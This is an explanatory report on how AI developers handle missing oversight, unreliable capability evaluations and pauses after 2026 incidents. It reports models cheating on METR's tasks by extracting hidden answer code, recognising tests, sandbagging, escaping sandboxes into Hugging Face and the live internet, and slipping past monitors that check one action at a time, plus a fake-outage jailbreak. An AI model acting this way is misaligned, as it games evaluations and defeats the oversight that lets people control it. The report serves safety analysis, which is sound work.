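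The approval must also cover the exact action that runs. Some Claude Code users install small programs that automatically alter actions. If one of these programs changes an action after the server's review, Claude Code can refuse to run it because the server reviewed a different version.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three of its articles are relevant when a monitoring tool becomes unavailable.

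| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Mainly the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, notice anomalies, override its output and bring it to a "halt in a safe state" |
| 15 | The provider | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this |
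| 26 | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Competent, trained people must oversee the system, and the organisation must monitor it as the instructions for use describe, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk |

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

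None of the three articles specifies whether a system must fail open or closed when a monitor stops responding. Article 14 comes closest. Under it, a stop button has to leave the system in a safe state, so the provider must work out what that state is. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, which may be impossible if the monitoring tool has failed. But the outage doesn't directly trigger the duty to suspend use, which applies when there is reason to think the system presents a risk. Providers could remove the doubt by stating in the instructions how long the system may run without each monitor.

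Article 14 also requires that a system's overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's study suggests that awareness may not be enough. A provider whose human oversight is an approval button should have to show that the people using it refuse bad requests.

These rules probably wouldn't cover the database agent, because tidying customer records isn't normally a high-risk use. Its owner would still have to follow other laws, including those on personal data.

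### What developers ask of the model itself

Software around an agent can enforce a default, but developers also train models in how to behave when oversight is missing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and priorities the company wants its models to have. It asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is observing it. Claude therefore shouldn't do anything after a monitor times out that it wouldn't do while monitored, but the constitution doesn't treat the timeout as a reason to stop all work.

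A separate passage covers a more serious loss of oversight, in which Claude receives strong evidence that the people who normally direct it have lost control, for instance because someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Claude should then withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory". Even then, it shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

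OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on limits that the user and the agent agree in advance. A September 2025 revision added a rule for highly autonomous agents. The agreed scope must cover which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. It must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops unless an authorised user renews its permission. The agent therefore stops when the time runs out, even if nobody has noticed that its supervisors are unreachable.

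One argument for passivity is that a model's evidence of a takeover is usually text, which anyone could have written. Suppose a real takeover affects one conversation in a million, and someone falsely claims a takeover in one conversation in 10,000. Then only about 1 claim in 100 is true, and a model that took drastic action whenever it read such a claim would nearly always be acting on a false one. Copies of the same model also tend to reason alike, so a mistake might occur in thousands of conversations at once.

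Passivity also makes misbehaviour easier to recognise. If a model may never resist its operators, people who catch it resisting know that something has gone wrong, without having to decide whether its reasons were good. Anthropic acknowledges that this rule will sometimes prevent a model from doing good, and accepts this while people have no reliable way to verify a model's motives and judgement.

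Doing nothing can also cause harm, and the constitution warns against treating a refusal as automatically safe. If a model controls the cooling in a vaccine warehouse and simply stops, the vaccines may spoil. This is mostly a problem with the warehouse's design, because the operator can provide a safe fallback, such as an ordinary thermostat, and have the model hand over to it. Where no such fallback exists, the people who depend on the model bear the harm when it follows the instruction to be passive, which is a good reason not to give a model sole control of something that can't safely be left alone.

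Another objection is that someone can fake an outage. In one of Microsoft's examples of an attack on a chatbot, a message tells the chatbot that an update has disconnected it from the person it was talking to, and that it must now play a character without restrictions. However, Anthropic's constitution calls for more suspicion of requests to loosen a model's limits than of requests to tighten them, and OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to instructions that arrive inside documents or tool results. A false report that the monitor is down should therefore never give an attacker extra permissions.

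A fake outage could still stop useful work. If any message about stolen weights made a model passive, a prankster could shut down a company's customer service with one sentence. Requiring strong evidence helps, but it makes a model slower to react to a real takeover. For ordinary monitoring outages, the operator can avoid the problem by having the software around the model report the monitor's status through a channel users can't write to.

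Instructions to a model are also less dependable than restrictions in software. If a Claude Code user tells the agent not to upload anything, the classifier will treat this as a reason to block uploads. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and may lose it when the software condenses a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings that denies the action in every mode. The database company could tell its agent to delete nothing while the monitor is down, but it should also revoke the agent's permission to delete.

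## AI capability evaluations that cannot be run or trusted

Revoking an agent's permission to delete works because the company knows what the agent could do with it. A developer about to release a new model often can't tell from its tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers, and revoking a single permission would not remove the danger. Several developers have responded with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having a dangerous capability because tests cannot rule it out. They then apply the safeguards they would use if the capability were proven.

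### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined whether the model needed them. ASL-3 is the third AI Safety Level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It protects mainly against theft of the model's weights and against people of modest means and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic explained that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 did clearly better on key evaluations than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which hadn't needed it. The policy allowed Anthropic to use a higher standard than it was sure a model required. Starting early also gave staff time to improve the safeguards before anyone's safety clearly depended on them.

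OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as High without "definitive evidence" that it met this threshold. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI described its decision on GPT-5 in almost the same words. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because the company couldn't rule out the capability.

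A precautionary label tends to stay in place, because a test that couldn't clear one model is unlikely to clear a more capable successor. By the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Outsiders may also struggle to check what the label changes. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's standard for High security controls is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the company has met it.

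Anthropic took a looser approach to another uncertain case in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to the analysis its policy would have required above the threshold, without classifying the model as having crossed it.

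### How a suspicion about Astra became a finding

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

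On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that already met the requirements could continue. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

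Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It had also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to take full control of it. This is much stronger evidence than a high score, because the model did what the definition describes.

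The precaution was therefore right in Astra's case, and OpenAI had tightened its controls before it had proof. One case can't show how often such labels are right, and OpenAI was judging its own model. OpenAI still released Astra despite the finding because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, but it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

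### Scores that run off the scale

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. As with the 50 solved hacking problems considered earlier, a perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so its staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. A scoring system that records only whether each attack works would not have shown the use of zero-days, so it helps if people read what the model did as well as its score.

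Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Suppose that 95 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of harmless ones would pass such a test, and that a developer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that its model is dangerous. If the model fails, the suspicion drops to 3 per cent, but if it passes, the suspicion rises only to 28 per cent, so the test is much less useful once models start passing it. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

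A result can also depend on how the evaluator scores it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent AI testing organisation, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

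| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts. The same results therefore put the time horizon below, above or exactly at 20 hours.

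The best way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overestimates how well the model would do at research, where there is usually no hidden answer to copy. In a test of hacking ability, though, breaking into the test environment may be the skill being measured.

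METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. This is a reasonable substitute for the lost test, but a weaker one, because the scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, and a trend is a poor way to detect a sudden jump. OpenAI also had the right to review the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

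### Tests that a model may recognise

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding that they had broken a rule. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of tests before the training and 0.4 per cent after. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and that part would disappear in ordinary use.

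An evaluation is less informative than it appears if the model can recognise when it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all 200 tests, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than 1.5 per cent of the time. But if the model recognises 160 of the tests and would behave well in those regardless, only 40 are informative, and the limit rises to about 7 per cent. If it recognises 190, the limit is about 26 per cent. Evaluators can easily count only the tests in which a model writes down its suspicion, so they may not know how many it recognised.

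A model that can tell it is being tested might also do badly on purpose in tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Safe results are therefore less reliable than dangerous ones, because a model that fails to write a working browser attack may be hiding the skill. A successful attack shows that the model has the skill, once evaluators have ruled out cheating and leaked answers.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after preliminary tests, according to the system card (safety report) Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. Apollo found no serious misalignment in those tests, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long. Anthropic released the model based on its other assessments. Apollo's refusal was more useful than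 a weak all-clear would have been, because it disclosed a gap in the testing that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, too, reasoned about its test environment. It took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The warning is sensible, but it means that no test result would fully reassure a developer. To address this, METR says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't give them.

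OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's score alone can't show whether it is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or has learned to recognise such traps.

### Which default fits which failure

When a score is off the scale, the natural default is to assume the dangerous capability and apply the matching safeguards. Whether this is worthwhile depends on their cost. Let q be the probability that the model has the capability, H the expected harm if it does and nobody adds safeguards, e the fraction of that harm the safeguards prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

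q > C / (eH).

If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent 90 per cent of a $2 billion harm, they are worthwhile once the probability of that harm exceeds about 1.1 per cent. So a developer's inability to rule out the harm can be a good enough reason to act. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted $20 million.

Delay is harder to justify on these figures. Suppose it costs $300 million and prevents all the harm. It then costs $280 million more than the safeguards and saves at most the $200 million of harm that they would let through. If the harm is $20 billion, delay is better once the probability of harm exceeds 14 per cent, or 2.8 per cent if the safeguards stop only half of the harm instead of nine-tenths. The decision to delay therefore depends as much on how well the safeguards work as on what the evaluation can show.

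If a model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test, training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence that it refuses comes from similar tests. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning helps only partly, because Astra's written reasoning has become less informative. It is better to rely on limits meant to hold regardless of the model's abilities or goals, such as a test machine with no route to the internet. Even these limits need testing, because a very capable model may find a way through them.

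| Default | When it fits best | What it costs if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the capability and apply its safeguards | The score is off the scale, and tested safeguards already exist | Wrongly refused or interrupted work |
| Restrict access to vetted users | The capability has valuable uses, but safeguards for the public are unproven | Most users lose a useful tool |
| Limit what the model can reach | The model's good behaviour in tests may not carry over | Slower research and less useful agents |
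| Delay release | Severe harm could get past the safeguards, and a better test or safeguard is likely soon | Lost income, and later benefits for everyone |

OpenAI's documents describe some of these drawbacks. *Cyber Safety* says that when a classifier detects suspicious activity, it may send the request to the less capable GPT-5.2, though OpenAI expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. Astra's safeguards were more disruptive. OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security. People who defend computer systems also had to wait for some of Astra's most useful functions. That delay does harm if an attacker meanwhile finds a flaw that a defender could have fixed with Astra's help.

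Restricting a model works only if the restrictions hold. Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and released a version with them, called Fable. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Fable could pose foreseeable risks to national security if users can easily get around the safeguards. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. About 1 in 12 attempts still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the other safeguards to stop them.

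Delay helps only if the company learns something or improves its protection in the meantime. OpenAI went from suspicion to strong evidence about Astra in less than a month. Waiting for a biology trial to end before releasing a model could take much longer and still leave the question open, so a developer should know what it is waiting for before it chooses this default.

### When an evaluation is late or missing

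Developers' frameworks set deadlines for evaluations, but these rarely work like a nuclear plant's time limits. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It also found that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Its new policy extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush, which is a plausible reason because a hurried test can miss a dangerous skill. But Anthropic extended its own limit after missing it, whereas a US reactor owner has to persuade the regulator to allow an extension.

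The same 2024 revision replaced fixed tests with a requirement that developers make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold. This is close to failing closed, because a developer that hasn't run a test lacks some of the evidence it needs to make that case.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. If Anthropic determines that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff can report a breach of the policy, but a missed deadline doesn't automatically restrict the model, so the 30 days are not an allowed outage time.

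Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, including the chance that tests have failed to draw out a model's full ability. The code is more lenient about reporting deadlines, and allows a developer acting in good faith to deliver its full report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. This distinction seems sensible, provided that the evaluation itself is not late.

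### Whether one company can afford to wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge.

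Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others that a danger was real, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some safeguards it expected to need might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. For example, the research organisation RAND considered the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

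It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's later policy acknowledges that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

The argument is strong when customers can easily switch. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that causes $10 million of expected harm a year, and a rival's equally capable model would cause $20 million for the same amount of use. Withdrawing the model reduces total harm if fewer than half its users move to the rival, and increases it if more than half do. The argument is much weaker if no rival has a comparable model for users to switch to. It is also weaker if the danger is that a developer will lose control of its own model, because a rival's risk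 of losing control adds to that danger rather than replacing it.

Anthropic's current policy commits the company to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model, defined as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a similar commitment if there is strong evidence that all its competitors have good safeguards. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing, but hasn't promised to. So although missing information about a model is a reason for caution, the commitment to delay doesn't apply when Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether the conditions hold.

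Critics object to both the change and the reasoning behind it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep offers little protection in the situation people wanted it for. Anthropic's best reply is that it changed the policy openly before reaching the higher levels, instead of quietly weakening their definitions. Changing the policy openly was better than weakening the definitions, but it doesn't restore the lost default.

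Later events suggest that a leading company has more room to slow down than the argument implies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause in August and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of adopting a fixed delay. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said the training delay was proactive, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its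 shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, however, and a six-week delay may cost far less than an open-ended one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would find this out in time. The objection is serious because tests are among the main ways the company could find out, and their results can be off the scale or come from a model that may have recognised the test.

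## Pausing and restarting AI training and internal use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, testing or staff use of AI models after models got past the controls around them. Each then had to decide when the work could resume. A restart condition is what someone must show before a company lifts such a pause.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group use it internally under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when a restriction blocked them, whereas this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It then posted its results on a public website, as the test's instructions called for, although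 OpenAI had told it to use only an internal channel.

OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed this behaviour in advance. Its controls also checked actions one at a time, so the model could get past them with a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It hasn't published the length of the pause, but by 20 July limited use had been running again for several weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

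Replaying past failures is a good restart test because the safeguards can fail it, but this replay had weaknesses. In one of the failures the monitor missed, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out. The machine may have held nothing important, but the timeout shouldn't count in the monitor's favour.

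OpenAI also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its mistake. If the model misbehaves in all 20 replays and the monitor catches it every time, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor catches at least 86 per cent of similar cases. If the model misbehaves in only 10 of the replays and the monitor catches all 10, that figure falls to 74 per cent. OpenAI had also used the observed failures to design its new safeguards, so replaying those failures mainly shows that it has fixed known problems. A company could withhold a few incidents from the designers and use only those for the restart test.

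### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on staff use and on frontier training by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It left some other runs in which models could use tools unmonitored. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which did not cover the test, would have prevented the intrusion.

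OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon let them run code again in a more restricted way, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. It also paused RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and work on customer products were continuing by 18 August.

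The smaller runs let OpenAI check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked before restarting the largest one. This resembles the rule that lets a train with failed signals regain speed in stages. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, while some small experimental runs remained on hold.

The new monitoring came with a conservative default for uncertain alarms. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

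OpenAI later replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Half an hour of deliberation would still have left ample time to stop them, though a faster attack would leave less.

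Monitoring may be a greater burden than the two-week pause was. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models does, while two weeks is less than 4 per cent of a year.

### Anthropic's suspended tests

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic had also deliberately left off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests.

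The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concludes that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, although Anthropic took only a week to find and report the incidents once it started looking.

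Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks, while the rest of its training could continue. On 31 August it announced that testing would resume. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic decided to resume on the basis of these new measures while its own review was still under way and an independent review by METR was only planned, so no outsider had yet confirmed the measures' effect.

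Anthropic has since acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added tests for it, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. A model presumably passes by giving up or reporting the fault. The exercise would be a useful test before restarting training or internal use, provided the model doesn't recognise it.

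Suspending evaluations also leaves a developer knowing less about what its models can do. Precautionary classification would be a consistent default until testing resumes.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the live internet through a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report on what went wrong. OpenAI had judged the run safe because it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

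The first assumption was false, but the second held. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The August rule for the most serious alarms allowed 30 minutes, so if it applied here, staff took about five times the limit.

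OpenAI then extended the stop to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, but not to less capable ones. The company decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, even though the training had already been penalising that behaviour. It resumed training and internal use of the others on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which runs from the day of the incident. The wider pause may have been somewhat shorter, because the company decided on it only after stopping the first run.

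OpenAI has also built a tool called Control Room that can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the tool is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project's own stop mechanism. This should fix the mechanical failure, but it won't help much if people again spend two hours unsure whether to give the instruction.

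### Which rules existed beforehand

Well before 2026, developers had promised in general terms to stop work under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards for systems with Critical capabilities during development, not just before release. OpenAI was following this framework when it slowed work on Astra in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

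A rule that depends on a model's capability doesn't cover a broken sandbox around a less capable model, and Astra played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The risk procedures in OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework applied to models it had released, and only in some cases to internal use.

| What stopped | What existed beforehand | What the company decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Limited access under monitoring | Whether to pause, and how to test the new safeguards |
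| OpenAI's research and training after the Hugging Face intrusion | A general duty to halt if safeguards were insufficient | What to stop, for how long, and the security requirements for restarting |
| Anthropic's external cyber tests and higher-risk training | A general policy on catastrophic risks | What to suspend, and the new rules for testers |
| OpenAI's run of 20 September | An automatic stop, which failed, and the 30-minute rule | Never to resume training that model |
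| OpenAI's other frontier work in September | The assumptions behind its safety case | The wider pause and its restart condition |

Most of these pauses were therefore improvised under a general promise rather than set by operating defaults. The stop on 20 September came closest to a default, but it worked badly. Still, OpenAI had written the 30-minute rule only a month before it had a use for it, so a lesson from one incident can become relevant quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

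Improvising had one advantage after both intrusions, because OpenAI stopped far more than the run that had failed, while a narrow rule written in advance might have allowed the rest to continue. A better rule would stop everything that might rely on the failed safeguard, and let staff restart each activity once they have shown that it doesn't rely on that safeguard.

### Confidence and testable conditions

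In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This condition is easy to meet, because any new safeguard counts as additional and nobody outside the company can check how confident its managers are. The managers may also become more confident simply because the delay is getting expensive.

OpenAI's own report was more specific. Work would stay paused until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). Staff can test the first condition by trying the same route again. The second requires only that the red-teaming take place, so a company could meet it even if every attack succeeded.

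OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and later said, in a passage The Tribune quotes, that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That standard is weaker than finding no route at all. It may be reasonable if monitoring is reliable and staff can stop a run quickly, but in September they had failed to stop one quickly.

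A restart condition for that pause could have had three parts:

1. The original route fails in repeated tests.
2. A red team with a stated amount of time and computing power finds no route to the internet that the monitors miss. If it finds one, it starts again after the repair.
3. In an unannounced drill, staff or software stop a run within 30 minutes of the alert.

The third part matters because it tests what went wrong after the alarm.

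Even a strict red-teaming test cannot rule out escapes. If 1,000 independent escape attempts all fail, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of such attempts would succeed. But if a training run gives the model 100,000 similar opportunities, there could still be nearly 300 escapes. It is better to remove the escape route altogether where possible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline environments for this reason, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes training without live internet access the company's normal practice for frontier models.

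A pause of fixed length is easier to verify than one that ends when a testable condition is met, but reaching the end date doesn't show that it is safe to resume. A testable condition can also be too easy to meet, or so strict that managers abandon it when the pause becomes expensive. Writing the condition before the pause makes both problems less likely, because nobody yet knows which test would be convenient to pass.

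### Evidence before training continues

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as the ideal form of this documentation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

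A safety case helps set defaults because it lists what has to be true for the work to be safe. If one of those assumptions fails, the developer knows which runs depended on it and what must be shown again before those runs resume. The second column of the next table draws on the guidelines as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The last column gives a suggested default for each.

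| Assumption | Evidence OpenAI suggests | Default if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't escape | Attacks on the sandbox, and on every service the model could touch, by versions of the model saved during training | Stop all runs that share the environment |
| Staff will learn about misbehaviour | Live monitoring that misses little, and transcripts that nobody can alter | Stop runs that use tools |
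| Someone can stop a run before it does harm | An urgent alert to a person on call, and an automatic pause | Stop until a drill succeeds |
| The model's good behaviour isn't a response to being tested | Records of how often it recognises tests, with a threshold that blocks further progress | Give the model no wider access |

The attacks in the first row have to continue during training, because the model may learn to escape from a sandbox that held an earlier version. The developer should set the threshold in the last row in advance, as it would a restart condition.

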